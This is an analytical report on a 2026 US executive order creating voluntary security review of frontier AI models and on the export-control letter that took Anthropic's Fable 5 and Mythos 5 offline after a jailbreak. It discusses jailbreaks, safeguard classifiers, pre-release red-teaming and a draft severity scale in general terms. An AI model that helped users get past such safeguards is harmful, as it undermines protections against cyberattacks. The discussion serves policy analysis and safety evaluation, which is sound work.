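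The clause begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so it withholds a new power to require licences without forbidding agencies to use any they already have. Section 5(a) preserves agencies' existing powers, so an agency that could require a licence before the order could still require one afterwards.

Some evidence supports the broader reading. The clause covers the development, publication, release and distribution of new models, which is more than a drafter would need just to keep the review voluntary. Fortune reported that on the day of the signing the White House also posted that "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said that such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Companies could reasonably have taken the clause and the post as a statement of policy. But a president can change a policy at any time, and a social media post does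 not limit what the Commerce Department may do under an export statute.

On balance, the narrower reading is better. The disclaimer still has some effect under that reading, because an official who told a developer that it needed permission to release a model could not cite Section 3 as the authority and would need another legal basis. The clause is harder to apply to informal pressure, because it mentions only mandatory requirements and a private request to wait is not formally a requirement.

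### What the order leaves out

Trump cited no specific statute as authority for the review, unlike Biden for his reporting requirement. He invoked only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States", the standard opening of an executive order.

The order does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and it gives nobody the power to stop or delay a release, even if the NSA finds that the model is dangerous. A developer that ignores the framework faces no fine. By the first three of the five questions, then, Section 3 as written establishes voluntary testing.

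The standard is classified, and Section 5(c) says the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. This clause is routine and does not take away a company's rights under the Constitution or an act of Congress. But a developer could not sue merely because officials had kept a model for 40 days, leaked its details or turned down a sensible choice of partner. It would need to show that the officials had broken some other law.

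Arnold & Porter pointed out that the order does not mention consequences, formal or informal, for developers that stay out, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for taking part. For example, a standard from the voluntary framework could later become a condition of government contracts. Cooper and colleagues thought the more likely consequence was damage to a company's reputation if it skipped the review and its model later harmed national security. Neither contract conditions nor the risk to reputation would legally require the review, though a large enough contract could make refusing it unrealistic.

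### The testing agreements with CAISI

Officials were already testing unreleased models before the order. The US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, signed the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding.

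The Trump administration kept the testing and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the underlying model can do.

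| | CAISI agreements | Review under the order |
|---|---|---|
| Form | A separate agreement with each developer | One framework that developers can choose to join |
| Lead agency | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, with Commerce consulted |
| Risks examined | National security risks in general | Cyber capabilities |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
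| Official role in choosing early users | None announced | Joint selection |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

The order gave the leading role to security agencies and only a consulting role to the department that had done most of the announced testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein saw the May draft largely as an extension of CAISI's work with more coordination, but doubted that CAISI had the staff to review every model in a 90-day queue. They noted that developers had recently released six models in three months.

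CAISI's work became less visible at about the same time. By 11 May the Commerce Department had removed the announcement of the new agreements from its website (Reuters, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That month, Senator Ted Budd wrote that the country's capacity to evaluate frontier AI would only become more critical, in a letter copied to Lutnick and the head of the NSA (Budd, *CAISI Letter*).

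The centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though its NIST page still lists voluntary agreements among its tasks. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

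### Gaps in the review

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, examined the order in July. It noted that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had not covered every frontier developer or provided for public reporting of the results. It said the new review could also miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define the covered category too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problems.

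The order provides no new money, and the analysts found it unclear which agency would do the technical work of building the benchmark. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract attackers. Companies that take part may get closer help from the security agencies, but they may also face more probing questions about their model designs, training data and internal safety test results.

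These are mostly the weaknesses of a voluntary scheme, and the analysts asked Congress to consider whether to keep the scheme voluntary or require testing before release. They also suggested considering the order alongside the government's decision to make Anthropic suspend access to a model, because that decision could affect how willingly other companies comply.

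## The export control letter that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Trump's order gave officials until about 1 August to set up the voluntary review, but they intervened in a release long before then. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, and had withdrawn both by Friday night.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work, while Fable 5 was for general use. Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some way from anything dangerous.

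A *jailbreak* is a way of getting around a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a wide range. Anthropic said when it launched Fable that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually.

Officials knew the release was coming. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Another source made a weaker claim in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), saying that Anthropic announced its plans several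 times and officials did not object. Either way, the company had no document that protected it if officials changed their minds.

### From Amazon's report to the letter

Relations were already poor, partly because of a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, and the growth of Project Glasswing had made them worse. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, which the administration approved. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. If Herrera and Nolan's account is right, official approval played a larger part in the Glasswing expansion than Anthropic's public announcement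 suggested. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak in the days after the launch and told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. The Financial Times dated Jassy's conversation with officials to Friday and reported that he had raised broader concerns about frontier models. At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, Axios reported.

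An administration official said colleagues spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. Eastern call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" they did not explain. Anthropic did not comply. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

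The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to require one company to get a licence for certain exports without first making a public rule. Anthropic needed a licence to send the models to any destination or give them to any "foreign person" anywhere, including those on its own staff. The requirement applied "until further notice", and the letter explained how to apply for a licence.

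News reports differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason for the restrictions. Reuters reported that the letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions being necessary. Both descriptions are fair, because Lutnick named a category of risk but no incident or test result showing the risk was real.

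### Why Americans lost access too

The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve US citizens. But "foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including people living in the United States. Anthropic already kept its models out of adversary countries, which it could do largely by checking users' locations. Location is little help in identifying foreign persons inside the United States, where an American engineer and a visiting student from Seoul may log in from the same university.

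Anthropic said it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. Each mistake could have exposed the company to criminal penalties. Business customers would have had the same difficulty verifying the nationality of their own staff. Anthropic therefore asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for "all users in all regions", LBC reported.

The company had few alternatives that evening. It could have applied for a licence, but the models would still have been unavailable to foreigners while officials considered it. Checking passports would eventually have restored access for Americans, but not that night. The company could also have kept the service running and argued that a model's answers are not exports. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this reading of the law was plausible, but wrote in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that acting on it would be "utterly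 insane" while a negotiated settlement was still possible.

Lutnick seems to have understood the effect on Americans. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the call, that Amodei told Lutnick that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." The sources are anonymous, but their account fits the order of events. Earlier that day, officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether, a request that had no legal force by itself. When the company declined, Commerce achieved the same result by using a power over foreign access.

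A rule about foreigners gave the government power over domestic release because Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones. A developer that had verified every customer's nationality could have kept serving Americans, although it would still have lost its foreign customers and had to keep its foreign engineers away from the models. The power is therefore weaker against a small service with known customers and strongest against a product that anyone can sign up for.

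An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Neither statement is a published rule, and the letter named only two models from one company. But other developers had the same difficulty checking nationality, so they had reason to take the official's remark seriously.

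### Two accounts of the cause

David Sacks, by then co-chair of a presidential advisory council on science and technology, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said the government had warned Anthropic of the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks wrote that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic rejected a "reasonable safety request" (quoted in Reece, 2026). He denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the decision. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that officials would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

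Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find these flaws without a jailbreak. On 12 June, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Anthropic gave a more detailed account at the end of the month, conceding that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

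Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the government's response was far out of proportion to Amazon's findings. She was the only outside expert known to have read the report, which Anthropic had given her. Her assessment is useful support for the company's account, but few others could check the report themselves.

The best argument for the government is that a failed safeguard can matter even if the first failure is harmless. Amazon's researchers might have found only minor flaws because they tried only simple tasks. Anthropic's comparison covered only the flaws in the report, so it could not rule out that the same technique would unlock something worse. Mowshowitz proposed taking real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found a serious flaw that weaker models missed, and testing whether the jailbreak let Fable find it too. If Fable did no better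 than GPT-5.5, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability.

On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case about how serious the jailbreak was. Sacks is right that the company refused to take the model down when officials asked. His claim that it also refused to fix the jailbreak is harder to judge, because the fix was a newly trained classifier, which Anthropic could hardly have built in the 90 minutes it says it had. Mowshowitz dismissed the government's technical case but still thought Anthropic should have withdrawn Fable while it argued.

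Officials also gave reasons largely unrelated to the jailbreak. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). A better safeguard on Fable would not have met that condition. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). Mowshowitz, citing The Verge, attributed the suspicion to confusion with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

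These other reasons might help explain why the letter covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable's safeguards does not obviously justify taking a separate version, with fewer safeguards, away from a small group of vetted security teams.

### Customers, security teams and the NSA

Fable had been available for three days, but Anthropic said it had already deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. The company's other models stayed online. Security teams using Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems had to stop. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the restriction shortened the time defenders had to prepare before attackers made full use of such models. She added that a ban on foreign nationals could split security teams, many of which depend on staff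 who are not US citizens.

On Sunday 14 June more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the ban. SC Media reported that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led the group. They argued in their letter that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Many of the signatories worked for companies that wanted to use the models, but the restriction was also supposed to protect their systems.

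Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that the NSA had also told some of its analysts they could no longer use Mythos 5, although the agency may still have been able to use earlier versions. Red teams, which try to break into the government's own networks so that it can fix the weaknesses, were among those that lost access, according to a US official quoted by The Economist's defence editor. These teams had been given permission to use the model through Project Glasswing. The NSA had reportedly pushed for export controls, and parts of it lost access even though the letter did not forbid its American staff to use the model.

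Britain asked for an exemption for its citizens and companies, and the administration refused. A US official told the New York Post that an exemption for another country would be "completely illogical", even for a close ally. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers described the power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to develop its own AI. Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with suppliers outside the United States.

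### The models return

Anthropic's senior technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say is impossible for any current model. By Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared method for judging how dangerous a jailbreak is.

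Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on 26 June. He addressed it to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder and its chief compute officer; the first letter had gone to Amodei. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic could now give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

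| Who wanted access | 12 June | 26 June | 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign employees of listed organisations, to Mythos 5 | Licence required | No licence | No licence |
| Anthropic's foreign employees, to Mythos 5 | Licence required | No licence | No licence |
| Other foreign nationals, to Mythos 5 | Licence required | Licence required | No licence |
| Any foreign national, to Fable 5 | Licence required | Licence required | No licence |

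The table covers only foreign nationals because the letters formally regulated nobody else. In practice, the annex also determined which Americans could use Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved a set of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An American utility not on the list still had no access to the model, even though no export rule prevented its American staff from using it.

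Anthropic made one technical change to Fable, a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said that CAISI researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the change and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers did not share the view that Fable had been poorly protected.

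Anthropic also made three promises that, according to Sobhan, Lutnick gave as grounds for lifting the controls: to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The last promise extended to unreleased models, although the order had concerned two existing ones. Lutnick said that Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

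Anthropic committed to provide earlier government access to powerful models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. It was already doing some of this. It still described the common standard it hoped to develop with officials as voluntary, and asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

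Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their draft considers four things:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily other people could discover it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first of these. Anthropic has an interest in a scale that would have rated the jailbreak as minor, because it has just lost a product over it. But officials had published no scale of their own, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell in advance what would lead to a letter.

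### Questions from Congress

Four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. They warned in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026) that the action could restrict the use of advanced models within the United States. They asked twelve questions, including what evidence the department had, whether it had tested competing models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access.

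Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments help review ordinary export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval. Commerce could therefore impose the requirement on Anthropic with less consultation than it would normally need to grant a licence.

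Kessler would neither confirm nor deny the reports about Jassy. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he said that was the job of another part of the department, and cited CAISI. He did not make clear whether CAISI had assessed Amazon's finding before the letter went out. If officials first heard of the finding on Thursday, they had little more than a day to assess it.

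Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the June order. The order has no such penalty, but Kessler was now telling developers they could face export controls if they stayed out of the voluntary review.

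His warning may bring more models in for testing. It could also reduce trust, a legal expert told Bloomberg Government in June. A developer has less reason to share a model if it thinks the government misreads test results and acts drastically on them. Anthropic had cooperated with testing before the launch, and both models still went offline within days.

Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier releases, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

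Brown held several conversations with Lutnick and Cairncross that helped repair the relationship, according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). On 1 September an interviewer asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he said. "They've done what we asked."

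## Whether export control law allowed the letter

The Commerce Department can use a letter to stop a company from exporting a product, and it has often done so with computer chips. Whether it could stop foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this way depends on whether using a hosted model counts as an export. The customer sends a question and reads an answer, but never receives the model. No court has decided this question. Under the published rules, Commerce probably exceeded its powers by restricting ordinary customers, though it would have had some credible arguments.

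### The Act and the "is informed" letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. BIS applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which rely largely on the Commerce Control List. The list gives each controlled item a classification number, and an exporter looks up its product and the destination to find out whether it needs a licence. Model weights had an entry on the list for a few months in 2025, until Commerce abandoned Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

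Other rules depend on who will use an item and for what, and these can cover items that are not on the list. Under these rules, the bureau can send an exporter an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for the sales the letter describes. Without a letter, the exporter has to judge for itself whether a buyer is suspect. The bureau does not have to publish the letter.

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has fairly regularly used such letters to require licences for dealings with particular parties involving chips and chipmaking equipment, and has often followed the letters with public restrictions. The law firm HSF Kramer noted that the chip designer Nvidia received letters about exports to China as recently as 2025.

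Those letters concerned physical products and known buyers or destinations. Lutnick's letter, as News Times quoted it, applied to "any destination worldwide" and to any foreign person "wherever located". He cited one regulation and one section of the Act in support, and each has a different weakness.

### Military-intelligence users in named countries

The regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* (title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations), concerns military intelligence in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a further group of countries that includes Iran and North Korea. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its product is going to a military-intelligence organisation of one of these countries. Under paragraph (b), the bureau may also tell an exporter that it needs a licence for "specific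 exports" because there is an "unacceptable risk" that the product will end up with such an organisation.

The definition of a military-intelligence user is fairly narrow. It covers the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of a country's armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU. A civilian ministry or a private hacker in Moscow would not qualify, though other rules might apply to them.

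Paragraph (b) helps the government in two ways. It applies even to products that are not on the Commerce Control List, so Commerce did not need an entry for AI models before it wrote to Anthropic. It also covers diversion, in which a harmless buyer passes the product on, so Commerce could require a licence for a sale to a firm in Dubai if it thought the firm might supply the GRU. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for finding such a risk. Lutnick wrote in his second letter, on 26 June, that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", according to Axios.

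The letter went much further. It applied to a hospital in Norway and a Canadian student in Ohio, neither with any obvious connection to military intelligence in the listed countries. To justify it under paragraph (b), Commerce would have to argue that every foreign user posed an unacceptable risk of diversion. The paragraph also refers to specific exports, and a requirement covering all exports of a product is hard to describe that way, though government lawyers could argue that the letter was specific because it named two products and one exporter. Mayer Brown knew of no precedent for using these grounds to impose a worldwide licence requirement on every foreign person.

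Section 744.22 also lowered Anthropic's chances of getting a licence. Officials review applications under it "with a presumption of denial", and they would have reviewed the application Lutnick invited that way even for a customer in an allied country.

### Interim controls on emerging technology

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, has no list of countries and is the best statutory support for Lutnick's method. Congress told the Commerce Secretary to control certain technologies and let the department start with temporary controls, for example by "informing a person that a license is required" (U.S. Code), which is almost exactly what Lutnick did.

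However, the power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, the president leads a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security (U.S. Code's *Title 50*). The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would keep it from spreading. The process must include a public notice and comment period.

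The letter came three days after the models launched, which left no time for a public comment period on them. Officials have published no earlier, more general finding that identifies frontier models, though they might say they had made one. S&P Global reported that Kessler told the House the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. That may be right for a letter under section 744.22, but it is much harder to defend under section 4817, where several agencies identify the technology together.

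The government's best reply is that "interim" implies speed. Congress presumably allowed temporary controls so that Commerce could act before it finished writing a rule, and a sudden danger is a good reason to use them. But Congress wrote that the interim controls apply to technology already identified, so Commerce can use them to act quickly only after the technology has been identified.

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on 18 June focused on this gap. Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology and, if not, what allowed it to skip that process. They also asked for the factual basis for a military-intelligence risk, whether other developers had received similar letters, and whether Commerce would go through public rulemaking before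 imposing the control generally. Liccardo's office published the letter, which requested answers by 26 June, the day Lutnick began easing the controls.

Commerce had a more conventional option in 0Y521, a temporary classification in the regulations for items that the bureau wants to control before settling on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could use it to publish technical thresholds for AI models. Every developer would then know which models were covered, which none of them knew in June.

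### A prompt from Texas

Lutnick's letter required a licence for any "export, re-export, or transfer (in-country)" of the models, including deemed exports. For example, a Canadian engineer working in Austin on a temporary visa might ask Fable 5 to find a bug in her company's booking website. Her prompt would go to a server in Virginia, where the model would write an answer, and the answer would appear on her screen in Texas. The legal question is whether Anthropic would have exported, re-exported or transferred the model by letting her use it this way.

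She is a foreign person. The deemed export rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with protected status, but not people who have only a temporary visa, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*.

The first definition of "export" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. Her prompt and the answer travelled between Texas and Virginia, so nothing left the country.

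The remaining possibility is a deemed export, which Anthropic makes if it releases or otherwise transfers "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to her most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, here Canada. Section 744.22 does not list Canada, so a deemed export to her would fall under that section only if officials feared she would pass the technology on.

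The remaining question is whether Anthropic released any technology or source code. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release can occur when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange. Our engineer inspects only an answer about her website. She does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code, and could not work out any of them from the answer.

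The bureau added this definition in 2016. Its final rule said that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one, because neither reveals the technology (Harvard Law Review). For example, a foreign visitor who walks past a machine on a factory floor has not received the technology for building it unless seeing the machine reveals that technology. Law firms read the rule similarly at the time. *Get Ready Here They Come* told exporters that an inspection must reveal controlled technology or source code to count as a release. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions* was slightly more cautious, advising that potential access alone is "not necessarily" enough. Commerce therefore has a little room to argue that some kinds of access count as a release.

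Under these definitions, Anthropic did not export Fable 5 to the engineer. It sent her a written answer. If that answer had contained controlled technology, Anthropic would have released that technology, but a bug fix for a booking website contains none. If she moved back to Toronto and asked the same question, Anthropic would be transmitting the answer out of the United States, but the model would still be in Virginia.

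### Cloud services, object code and published software

The bureau had taken the same approach to other hosted software. Its advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software in the cloud as outside export controls, as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown pointed out that companies had relied widely on the opinions and that all three were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. Commerce can change its position on an advisory opinion, but a company that checked the website on 11 June would have concluded that selling access to a model did not require a licence.

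The treatment of object code supports the same conclusion. The definition of a deemed export covers source code "but not object code", so a US company can give a foreign engineer in Texas a finished program to run without making a deemed export. The drafters excluded object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it, slowly and imperfectly. A customer of Fable 5 receives much less than a finished program.

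The regulations also exempt published software. Harvard Law Review called this a plausible argument for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was very widely used. The exemption fits awkwardly, because Anthropic had given the public access to the model but kept the software itself secret. It suits an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 much better.

If Commerce argued that letting someone use a model amounts to releasing it, Anthropic could still reply that it had released Fable 5 to practically anyone who wanted it, which looks a lot like publication. That reply would not work for Mythos 5, which only a small number of vetted organisations could use.

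### Arguments for the government

The general case for the government, made by the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, is that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a persuasive description of the law's purpose. To win in court, however, the government would also need to show what Anthropic had exported, and several things could count as the export.

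The model weights fit the law best. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called them "the actual technology item itself". A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights has probably received controlled technology, so the letter may well have been valid for such staff. This is not certain, because the regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not specify that item. If a court instead treated weights like object code, which they resemble, giving them to an employee in California would not be a deemed export.

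A control on weights would in any case not have affected customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. Rozenshtein also thought it could backfire by shutting out some of the researchers who would have to fix the safeguards.

Another possibility is that the model's answers are themselves technology. Rozenshtein noted that the definition covers information necessary for the "development" or "use" of other controlled items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 wrote working instructions for building a controlled hacking tool and sent them to a user in Minsk, the user would have received the instructions, so the problem about release would not arise. This is the most promising theory for the government because it concerns the information that officials were worried about.

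The theory does not fit the letter. Lutnick required a licence for the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer or the controlled items those answers might help someone build. Harvard Law Review added that most of the answers did not exist yet, so banning them would mean banning potential access, which the bureau had said was not a release. The theory also covers very little of what people use a general-purpose model for. It would support a rule against giving foreigners certain cyber assistance, and Anthropic already had classifiers to enforce something close to that.

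Commerce could also argue that customers can copy a model through *distillation*, in which a developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic had complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories were doing this to its models, which would have been awkward for it in court. But distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities, doesn't reveal its weights, and takes far more than one engineer's question about a website. A limit on bulk use would address it. The Harvard Law Review compared distillation to the reconstruction of source code. Handing over object code is not a deemed export, even though the recipient might rebuild the source code from it. By the same logic, the chance of distillation should not make the use of a hosted model an export.

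The last, precautionary argument is that if nobody can tell in advance which answers will be dangerous, and the safeguards do not reliably catch them, stopping all foreign use may be the only safe course. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would need this argument to defend the letter, and that the argument would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which the two sides disputed. Section 744.22 allows officials to act on a risk before any harm occurs.

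But precaution can justify only the breadth of an export control, not treating something else as an export. The government would first have to show that at least some answers are technology and that it could not separate them from the rest. It would also have to explain why a risk from military intelligence in the listed countries required a ban that covered Norwegian hospitals.

Another reading makes the letter lawful but nearly useless. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, wrote that it was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all" (Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*). An API is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model. Lutnick had required a licence to export the models, so if ordinary use does not export a model, Anthropic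 could have kept serving customers everywhere without breaching the letter. Lutnick clearly meant to restrict more than this. His second letter exempted named organisations from the requirement, which would make little sense if using the model had never needed a licence.

### The Remote Access Security Act

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over the internet. Rozenshtein wrote that the House thought the bill necessary because the existing rules had not traditionally covered such use. The bill was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown took the bill as a sign that Congress believed Commerce needed more authority, whereas the letter was based on the assumption that Commerce already had it.

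This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because one chamber's vote in 2026 cannot establish what the whole Congress meant in 2018, and legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt rather than to create a new power. The bill carries more weight alongside the three advisory opinions, since the agency and the House apparently understood the law the same way. It would also help a company that invoked the major questions doctrine, because courts would find it harder to read clear authorisation into an old statute while Congress is still debating whether to grant the power.

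The bill would have given Commerce power over remote access, so the department could have treated a prompt sent from Toronto as subject to its regulation. But Commerce would still have needed a valid reason to restrict users in every country at once, so the bill alone would not have made the letter lawful.

### Sanctions as an alternative

The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control imposes sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law that Trump also used for his tariffs. In one respect, IEEPA suits hosted AI better than export control law does, because it covers transactions and dealings in property, so officials don't have to show that a technology has moved. Treasury's sanctions on Russia already apply to certain cloud-based services. If officials wanted to stop a list of Russian organisations from using Fable 5, sanctions would be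 the more natural tool.

The president's emergency powers would be a poor basis for what Lutnick did. The Berman Amendment, a later addition to the statute, bars the president from using them to restrict "informational materials". Congress wanted to keep sanctions from interfering with the exchange of information and ideas. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable and its answers arguably qualify. A legal memo or essay written by a model looks much like other written material, although a court might treat working attack code differently. The 2018 Act has no equivalent exemption.

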